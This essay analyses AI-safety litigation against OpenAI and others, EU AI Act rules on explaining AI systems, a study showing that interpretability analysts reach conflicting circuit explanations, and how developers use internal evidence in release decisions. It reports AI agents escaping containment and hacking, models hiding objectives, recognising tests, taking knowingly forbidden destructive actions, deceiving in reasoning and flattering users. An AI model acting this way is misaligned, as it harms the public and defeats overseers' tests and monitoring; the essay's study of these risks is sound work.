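| Elon Musk, 2014 and 2023 | AI is like "summoning the demon" and could destroy civilisation | General remarks about the technology |
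| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will probably lead to the end of the world | He said it before OpenAI existed, probably as a joke |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI as capable as people could arrive by 2030 and do severe harm | Concerns a future kind of system |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | There is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | A personal estimate |

Even *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opponent's article in Scientific American, accepts that Altman was probably joking. It gives a fuller version of his sentence, with "sort of" in the middle. Mark Zuckerberg's statement is milder still. He listed keeping humanity in control as a concern, which is not an admission that Meta has lost control of anything.

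The speakers in all of these statements are discussing danger, and none of them says that their own company fails to understand its models. The complaint's sentence about black boxes has no citation. Amodei's 2025 admission that developers do not understand their own creations would support it better, and so would the open letter that Musk signed in March 2023. According to Contrary Research, the letter described an arms race to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control, although Musk was then describing other people's systems.

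The companies did not *fully* understand their models in 2023 and still do not, and they could safely concede this. The dispute is over whether they understand them well enough to keep the public safe, and none of the quoted statements settles that.

### Control without understanding

A model that its developer does not understand may still be acceptably safe if the developer tests, confines and monitors it effectively, just as a laboratory can keep a virus it does not understand behind sealed doors. A developer could also understand a model well and still release it carelessly.

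The complaint is strongest where it describes these precautions failing. It says that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also says that other agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

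Hardly any of this depends on opacity. If a company's agents escape and it doesn't notice for days, it has a problem with containment and monitoring, whether or not it can interpret the models' weights. The incidents are better evidence of poor control than any executive's prediction about the end of the world. They also suggest a narrower remedy, because a company can build stronger barriers and better alarms before it can explain its models.

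Flaws in testing are harder to fix because some models behave differently when tested. Anthropic has now told investors that this problem may be getting worse.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. These risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and Amodei's reputation.

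The passages Nolan quotes are mostly about control and measurement. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. If they misbehaved in that work, they could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models.

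These statements are more useful to the non-profits than anything Altman said in 2015 because they are recent and come from the company itself, about its own models. They also weaken the best answer to the black-box argument, which is that a developer can rely on tests even if it does not understand its models. That answer is less convincing if the developer expects the tests to become less informative.

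The complaint cites a different passage, from an amended version filed two days before the suit, where Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Courts prefer to award damages where money can repair the harm, so the plaintiffs have a better argument for an order preventing the harm if it would be too large for anyone to pay for. They must still show that the harm is likely enough to justify the order.

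### Why a warning to investors can help other people sue

People who buy shares can sue a company if its registration statement left out an important risk. A company that discloses the risk gains protection, because buyers can hardly complain that it misled them when they could consider the risk in deciding what the shares were worth.

Investors accept the risks that a prospectus discloses, but the public does not. A member of the public harmed by Claude could use the prospectus as evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk, much as a visitor who falls through rotten stairs can use a letter in which the owner warned a buyer about them. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't give outsiders much more. The company must balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce that duty.

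The warning is weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Lawyers have good reason to list even remote risks, and they write that things "could" or "may" happen. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who treats misbehaving agents as an operational risk that may reach investors as legal liability, not as science fiction. But a company selling shares also wants to reassure buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. A court should probably take the warnings as proof that Anthropic knew of these risks, and use other evidence to judge how large they are.

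If plaintiffs can quote a company's admissions against it, companies have a reason to say less about their models. American courts usually refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs, but no such rule protects warnings. Securities law requires a company to keep disclosing serious risks to investors, but a worried lawyer could still persuade it to publish less safety research. Courts can make companies less wary of publishing by asking mainly what the company did once it knew of a risk. A developer that found a danger, published it and acted on it should then be better off than one that never looked.

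### Should a court halt development?

The non-profits can make a serious case without exaggerating how little anyone knows. Developers that cannot explain their models depend on testing, containment and monitoring. Anthropic expects its measurements to get worse, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment, which OpenAI was slow to notice. Lack of understanding matters much more when these safeguards are failing too. The worst outcomes would also be irreversible, so proof could come too late to prevent them.

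The companies also cannot easily stop on their own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. Using models this way is the first practice on the non-profits' list. But according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, users have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their promise to slow down together illegally restrains competition. A court order would bind all five companies, and it would be hard to accuse them of colluding for obeying it.

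The defendants have good answers. Every incident named in the complaint's opening paragraph involves OpenAI or Anthropic, and a court would normally want evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX before stopping their work. The five practices also differ greatly in their legal status, since hacking a stranger's computer is already illegal but no statute forbids developing a very intelligent machine. If the order covers only new models, the existing ones, including those that escaped, would stay in use even though they are also black boxes. The non-profits would reply that more capable models are more dangerous, which is plausible but is an argument about capability rather than opacity.

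An order against five American companies would also leave every other developer free to continue. A judge might reasonably conclude that elected lawmakers should decide whether a whole industry stops.

An order on containment would be easier to justify on the evidence so far. A court could forbid a company to run agents with a route to the internet until an outside expert had tested the barriers, and require it to report escapes promptly. A judge could enforce that without deciding how well anyone understands a neural network. Florida asked for something closer to this in September, when it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Plaintiffs can cite the pause as proof that stopping is practicable, though OpenAI can argue that it makes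 an order unnecessary.

### Florida's case against ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, the first American state to do so. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of unfair and deceptive trade practices and negligence, among other things. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says the state also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. Semafor's *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its safety mechanisms.

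In its account of the facts, the state complains that OpenAI's terms of use don't give consumers a reasonable chance to understand how ChatGPT operates. OpenAI could fix that by writing clearer terms. The state does not argue there that ChatGPT is dangerous because nobody understands it.

Much of the evidence consists of conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after long exchanges in which ChatGPT, according to the complaint, encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how his handgun worked, and it answered. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading those logs.

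Logs also make it possible to measure a model's behavior without access to its weights. ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. A former safety researcher reviewed the conversation and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Florida then blames choices OpenAI made in designing and releasing ChatGPT. The chatbot speaks as "I", keeps conversations going and, since 2024, has remembered what users told it unless they turn the feature off. The complaint also says OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and allowed one week for safety tests that needed months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Such an admission is more damaging than admitting that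 the company does not understand its models, because it describes something the company could have done differently.

### Causation and foreseeability from the outside

Proving that ChatGPT's words caused someone's death depends largely on evidence about that person. A lawyer has to show that the person would not have acted as they did without those words, using their messages, their medical history and accounts from people who knew them. Even a complete explanation of every neuron in GPT-4o would not establish this.

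A plaintiff may also have to prove that a particular design choice produced the words. If OpenAI has kept the old model, an expert can test this by running the conversation with the memory feature on and off, as Marta's expert did. American plaintiffs need such evidence more than European ones will, because they cannot rely on a presumption of defect. The model's complexity would not prevent this experiment, but secrecy could, since the expert needs access to the right version of the model and its settings.

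Foreseeability is even easier to prove. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that unsafe input might lead the model to produce undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". A company that publishes such a warning can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a chatbot to give a gunman advice, though it can still argue that it took reasonable precautions.

Opacity could help OpenAI dispute intent. Florida says the company designed ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users, to keep them talking. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It could say that the sycophancy emerged from training and that nobody chose it, which is believable because nobody designed the model line by line. But under Florida's statute a violation is wilful, and can cost $10,000, if the company "knew or should have known" that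 its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Continuing to offer the model after noticing the sycophancy was a decision, however the sycophancy arose.

Evidence from inside the model might sometimes strengthen a claim. Suppose a probe showed that a pattern associated with suicidal users was strongly active throughout a conversation. The plaintiff could argue that OpenAI could have used the same probe, which takes little compute, to detect the pattern and interrupt the conversation. In a case like Raine's, this evidence would add little, because software that read only his messages could have detected his distress. It would matter more if a user never stated his intentions outright.

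### Other chatbot suits, and the order the states want

Private plaintiffs use similar evidence. In 2024, the public-interest group Tech Justice Law filed what it calls the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, Character.AI. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* says its lawyers use established doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* reports that the group helped bring seven cases against OpenAI in California in 2025.

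Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the non-profits' complaint, also represents a woman who says ChatGPT harmed her mental health. In that case, NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* quotes him blaming the "clear and knowing designs" that OpenAI put into its products. The two cases are consistent, because a company can knowingly choose to make a chatbot warm and agreeable without understanding how the model produces such responses.

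*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares these suits with the campaign against cigarette makers. The comparison also holds for the science, because epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer decades before biologists worked out in detail how it damages cells. But the epidemiologists could study very large numbers of smokers, while a chatbot case often concerns one person and one long conversation.

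Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They can try to prove the coaching from logs, as Florida does. But besides financial penalties, they want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. If "ensure" means "prove", no developer can do that with today's methods, and the order would in effect be a ban. If it means passing specified tests, the court would have to choose the tests and decide how far to trust the results, given that a model may be concealing its objectives.

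## The EU AI Act: whether an account of a model's internals can serve as compliance evidence

If the eight states suing OpenAI get the order they want, a court will have to decide what counts as evidence that a model is safe. European lawmakers have already settled part of that question in the AI Act, which lists what developers must document and explain. Its main provisions on understanding an AI system do not require anyone to explain the system's internal mechanism. A developer may still offer such an explanation as evidence of compliance, but an August 2026 study of a small language model suggests that a second competent analyst could easily reach a different explanation.

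### What the Act requires

The Act's most relevant provisions apply to high-risk systems, such as programs for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. For example, if an employer buys and uses a program that ranks job applicants, the company that developed and sold it is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

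Article 13 requires the provider to make the program transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the program's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, as well as any features that help explain its output, but the last only "where applicable". If the program gives an applicant 62 points out of 100, the employer needs to know what the score measures and how often such scores are wrong, both of which the provider can learn from ordinary testing.

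*Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the program be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. A recruiter should be able to spot that the program marks down everyone with a career gap, but does not need to know which neurons are responsible. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so as these tools get cheaper and more reliable, a provider may find it harder to justify not giving them to recruiters.

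Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the program played and the main elements of the decision. The employer might answer that the program ranked her 40th out of 50, mainly because she lacked a certificate, and that a recruiter then rejected everyone below tenth place. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. The EU's top court set much the same standard under data protection law in the Austrian credit case. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

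Annex IV comes closest to requiring an account of how the system works. The provider's technical documentation must include the design specifications, "namely the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The provider must also explain its main design decisions, state the goal the system is designed to meet, and describe "the relevance of the different parameters".

Because these items come under design specifications, they most naturally refer to what the engineers decided. The provider could write that the program is a neural network, trained on ten years of applications to predict who would still be employed after a year. "Parameters" probably doesn't mean the model's weights here, although engineers also use the word that way. Nobody can state the relevance of each of a billion weights, so that reading would keep every large model out of high-risk uses, and lawmakers who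 intended such a ban would probably have said so.

None of these four provisions requires a mechanistic account. A provider can comply by using design documents, test results and, where someone needs reasons for a decision, a reliable method of ranking the inputs. This could change without a new Act, because Article 11 lets the Commission amend Annex IV in light of technical progress.

### When the rules start to apply

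Providers also have longer to prepare than they expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring programs, start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponing the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules were due to apply.

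Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

It is less clear whether lawmakers also postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amendment delays three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could argue that one of the delayed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Until someone settles this, a rejected applicant would be safer relying on data protection law.

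### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how these companies can evaluate a model, including benchmarks, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and experiments on models with deliberately planted faults. None of the examples is an interpretability method. The chapter does list a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among possible sources of risk. It also mentions making a model's chain of thought transparent as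 an emerging safety measure. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and it may not match what the model computed.

Under the code, interpretability could become an expected part of evaluation. Companies that sign the code promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If researchers came to consider examining a model's internals part of a good evaluation, a company would have to justify skipping it.

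Evaluations must also be reproducible, meaning that another team using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Samwald and colleagues separately suggest repeating an evaluation under different conditions to check that its results are accurate. An account of a model's internals can easily be reproducible and still fail this second check.

### Two analysts and one model

Suppose the provider hires two analysts to find the circuit that makes its program mark down applicants with career gaps. Each finds a circuit with 10 components, and 6 of these are the same, so they have found 14 different components in total. Researchers measure the overlap by dividing the shared components by the total:

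Overlap = 6 / 14 = 0.43

| Components | In early layers | In late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both analysts | 3 | 3 |
| Found only by the first | 3 | 1 |
| Found only by the second | 1 | 3 |

The first analyst finds 6 components in early layers and 4 in late ones, and reports that the program handles career gaps mainly in its early layers, while the second finds 4 in early layers and 6 in late ones, and reports that it handles them mainly in its late layers. Each can show a diagram and a successful experiment to support their report.

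A regulator has no known correct explanation to compare the diagrams with. If it accepts whichever explanation is most convincing, the provider can try several analysts or software settings and submit the result it prefers, much as a lender could choose among methods of ranking inputs. Two companies with identical programs could also get different decisions. If the regulator knows that other analysts would report the same thing, it can at least be confident that the provider did not get the result by picking an analyst.

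Agreement between analysts is worth checking first, because two contradictory reports cannot both be right. But agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because analysts can share a mistake. They can also agree on a claim that is true but too vague to be useful. Both of these analysts, for example, would sign a statement that the program uses early and late layers.

### How far the explanations moved

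*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Anna and Tom that the model has to finish with the right name. The model has 156 components with 32,491 connections between them. Mahale used a published software library to search for the connections responsible for the correct answer.

Anyone who runs such a search must choose, among other things, how to switch off the rest of the model and how to measure whether the remaining circuit still works. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only previously published options. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan in a public repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

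The plan allowed for 18,480 combinations of choices, but one of the seven search objectives crashed on the library's standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the required standard of performance in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might put in its Annex IV documentation. In the statement, the program recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and classed it as sparse, moderate or distributed by the number of components it used. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because it would have added its own variation.

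Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the maximum was about 88.9%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first, although both describe the same model doing the same task.

Agreeing on one choice in advance helped only a little:

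| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Options tried | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off the rest of the model | 7 | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to optimise | 6 | 70.2% |
| How strict a cut-off to use | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
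| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

### Could the circuits be the same mechanism in different words?

The circuits were not interchangeable. If they had been, their disagreement might have been harmless, because different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, about a tenth of the overlap in the example above. Mahale also checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the sentences, about what one would expect from unrelated circuits with the same success rates. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

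Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. The rate for random sets of connections on the same comparison was 38.2%, so the search had found something real about the model. The 27.1% is probably the fairer figure for a regulator, because a standard could easily fix the size of the circuit. Even at that rate, more than one in four pairs of analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour occurs.

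An auditor might also reject some of the circuits because they can barely do the task they are meant to explain. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size gave the right answer about 51% of the time.

Keeping only large circuits would not solve the problem, however. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large touched every component. The match between circuits is therefore not evidence about the model. With 1,000 or 2,000 connections, more than half of the pairs of circuits still produced different statements.

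### A rule for deciding what a provider may file

Mahale proposes that a provider list every choice a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option. The provider would run all the combinations and report what share of them supports the most common statement. A regulator would accept that statement if:

share supporting the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations have to agree. For GPT-2 small, 41.1% agreed. Mahale also tried simpler statements, like those a person affected by a decision might receive under Article 86. Even when only two statements were possible, only 72.9% of the combinations gave the more common one.

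The rule has the advantage that the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. It is also fairly lenient. If 8 of 10 analysts agree, the statement passes at a tolerance of 20%, even though 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) disagree.

Its main weakness is that the provider draws up the list. Suppose 40 of 60 combinations support a statement, which is 67% and not enough. The provider could add 40 minor variations on the settings that gave the result it wanted, raising the share to 80%. Something similar happened by accident in Mahale's data, where one of the four performance measures accounted for 52% of the circuits because the others rejected most of theirs. A regulator or standards body should therefore write the list.

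The rule would also make interpretability evidence more expensive. Mahale ran 1,320 searches to assess one explanation of one behaviour. Software can run that many cheaply on a model as small as GPT-2, but the provider of a large model would have to pay for many searches when it might otherwise have paid for one.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models, whose additional components could increase or reduce the disagreement. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, which has a different design, but had not done so when the paper came out. The software also lacked at least one defensible method of switching off parts of a model, so the range of defensible choices is wider than the study tested.

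The results concern circuits, so a regulator should not assume that probes or input rankings are equally unstable. Annex IV also does not require providers to say which layers a behaviour comes from. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence about a system's logic, but a provider can probably comply without it by describing the system's design and filing test results. The study is therefore a reason to distrust one kind of voluntary evidence, but it does not show that the Act requires something impossible.

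### Would standards make the results converge?

Scientists in other fields have dealt with similar disagreements by agreeing on procedures. In June 2026, researchers from the AI company Martian and several other organisations proposed doing the same for interpretability in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not fill a paper. Experts would use these posts to write guidelines for auditors and keep revising the guidelines. Software would track which assumptions each claim depends on and alert people who rely on a claim when one of its assumptions proves false.

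Under their draft guidelines, an analyst should test an explanation on randomly chosen data as well as on favourable examples, and report the cases where it fails. The analyst should also apply the method to a random or scrambled model. If it produces an equally good explanation for that model, the original explanation probably reflects the method more than the model being studied. This check would have shown that the agreement among Mahale's largest circuits was uninformative.

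The proposal cites precedents from biology, medicine and software. Biologists, for instance, agreed on the minimum information a researcher must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. The precedent supports better reporting, but reporting rules only let a second team see why its result differs, without making the results agree.

Martian's researchers and their co-authors expect some colleagues to object that an explanation is good enough if it works in practice. They reply that somebody still has to define "works", and that a method can pass one benchmark and fail in use. They answer critics who fear that standards will stifle new ideas by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers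 have tested it in practice. The platform has no users yet, and the proposal leaves open who would govern or enforce the guidelines.

A stricter standard could make analysts' results agree by specifying the settings they use. Doctors do something similar with blood pressure, which varies with posture and exertion. They measure it in a seated patient after a few minutes' rest so that readings are comparable. If every analyst of GPT-2 small made the same seven choices, their circuits would agree almost by definition.

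Mahale's results show how much a standard would have to specify, though they don't refute this reply. Agreement on the most influential choice still left 59.4% of pairs in conflict. A standards body could also specify the wrong choice. The methods used to switch off parts of the model and alter the prompts together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the performance measure explained less than 1%, yet the performance measure had the largest effect on what the provider would file.

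Settings fixed by decree also need a justification. Doctors trust the standard blood pressure reading because it helps predict strokes, not merely because they all take it the same way. Researchers could look for similar support by building models with a known mechanism and seeing which settings recover it. They could also check whether the resulting explanations predict failures nobody has seen yet, as Gao and colleagues did with nested brackets.

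The Act already has a place for a standard that passes such tests, because Annex IV requires providers to list the official European standards they have applied or describe what they did instead. Until such a standard exists, a provider that wants to show that its hiring program ignores nationality would do better to change the nationality on thousands of applications and compare the scores. A second auditor can repeat that test and should get nearly the same answer. The program might still infer nationality from other details, such as an applicant's school or languages. An experiment on the program's internals could help check for this, if the provider also reports how much the result changes under other reasonable settings.

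## Interpretability in developers' own release decisions

Anthropic already looks inside a model as well as testing it before release, and since autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. A regulator could more easily ask for such practices, since a developer can hardly call something impossible if it or a competitor already does it. But so far developers have mainly used evidence from inside models to help interpret behavioural tests. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, the reported reason was its results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

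### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's published description of a new model's abilities, risks and testing. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how internal evidence can correct a test result. In some tests the model's output included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns linked to recognising an artificial scenario, suppressed them and reran the tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Anthropic released the model despite the increase, but the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better than it was.

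For this experiment, the researchers needed only one pattern, a way to suppress it, and a count of bad answers before and after, rather than a full account of the model. The result is still open to challenge, because suppressing any pattern can make a model behave oddly. An analyst can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns just as strongly. It is harder to rule out that the model has another way of recognising a test, which the experiment did not affect.

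In February 2026, Anthropic used internal evidence more formally in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence included exploratory interpretability work and exercises with models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument will weaken as models improve, so more will depend on the assessment itself.

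In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Behavioural tests can reveal such actions, but Anthropic also used interpretability to find that the model appeared to be "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them. Clearer instructions might help a model that deletes files because it doesn't realise this is forbidden, but they will probably help less if the model already represents the action as forbidden and does it anyway. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The company applied the same results to Claude Fable 5, and the finding did not prevent that model's release.

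A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied largely on comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Comparing models this way saves work by letting researchers concentrate on what has changed, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

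Other parts of a release decision hardly involve interpretability. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers in ability, which can be assessed without tracing the model's circuits. Anthropic also cited consistent findings from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

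### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has relied more on chains of thought. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, down from 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. A chain of thought is easy to read and can contain an outright statement of intent, though it does not always match what the model computed.

OpenAI also says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that those for GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and attempts to evade oversight, among other risks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints of the same model (copies saved during training). Comparing checkpoints can show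 when a problem appeared, even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it.

Google DeepMind took a different approach in its 2025 safety reports on Gemini 2.5. It tested whether the model was good enough at stealth, and at understanding its own situation, to undermine human oversight. If a model can't deceive its overseers, its developer does not yet need to know whether it would try. This argument is sensible for a weak model, but it fails once a model shows these abilities or if it deliberately does badly on the tests.

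People outside an AI company can do little to verify what its system card says about a model's internals. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are. It does not evaluate the models. A reader of the Mythos 5 card could ask how Anthropic established that the model recognised its actions as transgressive, but could not repeat the experiment without access to the model's activations.

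### How the August 2026 risk report uses internal evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a fuller argument than a system card does. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and a second model that it calls Model 2. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims. Some concern what a model could do without anyone noticing, and others concern how well the company's safeguards would limit the damage. The third claim is the one to which interpretability matters most. It states that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and it has four supports:

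| Support | Kind of evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic models | Experience | Unlikely |
| Training processes designed adversarially | Experience with deliberate attempts to produce problems | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Reasoning about what the training could have taught | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Tests of behaviour, with evidence from internals | Unlikely |

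Internal evidence therefore appears mainly in the last row, alongside behavioural tests. Without the interpretability results, the argument would be weaker, but most of it would still stand.

None of the four supports is strong enough alone for the "very unlikely" in the main claim. The combination can be, provided the supports do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the first three leave a 5% chance that a model has a hidden, pervasive fault. Let p be that chance, and d the chance that the alignment assessment would find the fault if it existed. If the assessment finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance of a fault is:

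p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of finding a fault that exists (d) | Remaining chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

A clean result provides very little evidence unless someone knows d, the probability that the investigation would find a fault if one were present. Researchers can estimate d by planting faults in models and counting how many an investigator finds, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they gave agents a deliberately misaligned model to investigate. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise accidentally in training, so the estimate is probably too high.

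Internal evidence can raise d even if it is weaker than behavioural testing. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of faults and a search of the model's internals catches 40%. If the two methods fail independently, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76%. If the behavioural tests already catch every fault the internal search can find, the total stays at 60%. The main reason to examine the internals is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and such a model could pass any number of similar tests. Barez and colleagues likewise say that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models, but they think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to fill the gap.

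Anthropic makes a more cautious claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the insecure code with the 2024 trigger. It claims that the expected harm from such faults is low, not that they are very unlikely to exist. This is reasonable, because it is difficult to prove that a model contains nothing dangerous, but a company can limit harm from a fault it has not found. The argument therefore depends heavily on safeguards outside the model.

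The report admits four limitations. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Faults that appear only in some contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The first two would weaken several parts of the argument at once. For example, if earlier models also recognised tests, Anthropic's good experience with them would be less reassuring.

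### A higher risk rating and a redacted incident

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. By August it had raised its misalignment rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that raises its own rating is at least not treating the assessment as a formality, but neither rating uses a numerical scale that outsiders could check.

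Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August assessment. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Mythos 5 called the draft candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment.

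Claude noted its own conflict of interest, and a model's review of itself is not independent. But people can check the leak for themselves, and it is serious because a model that has seen a test in training may have learned the expected answers. Its good score is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In the calculation above, the leak would lower d.

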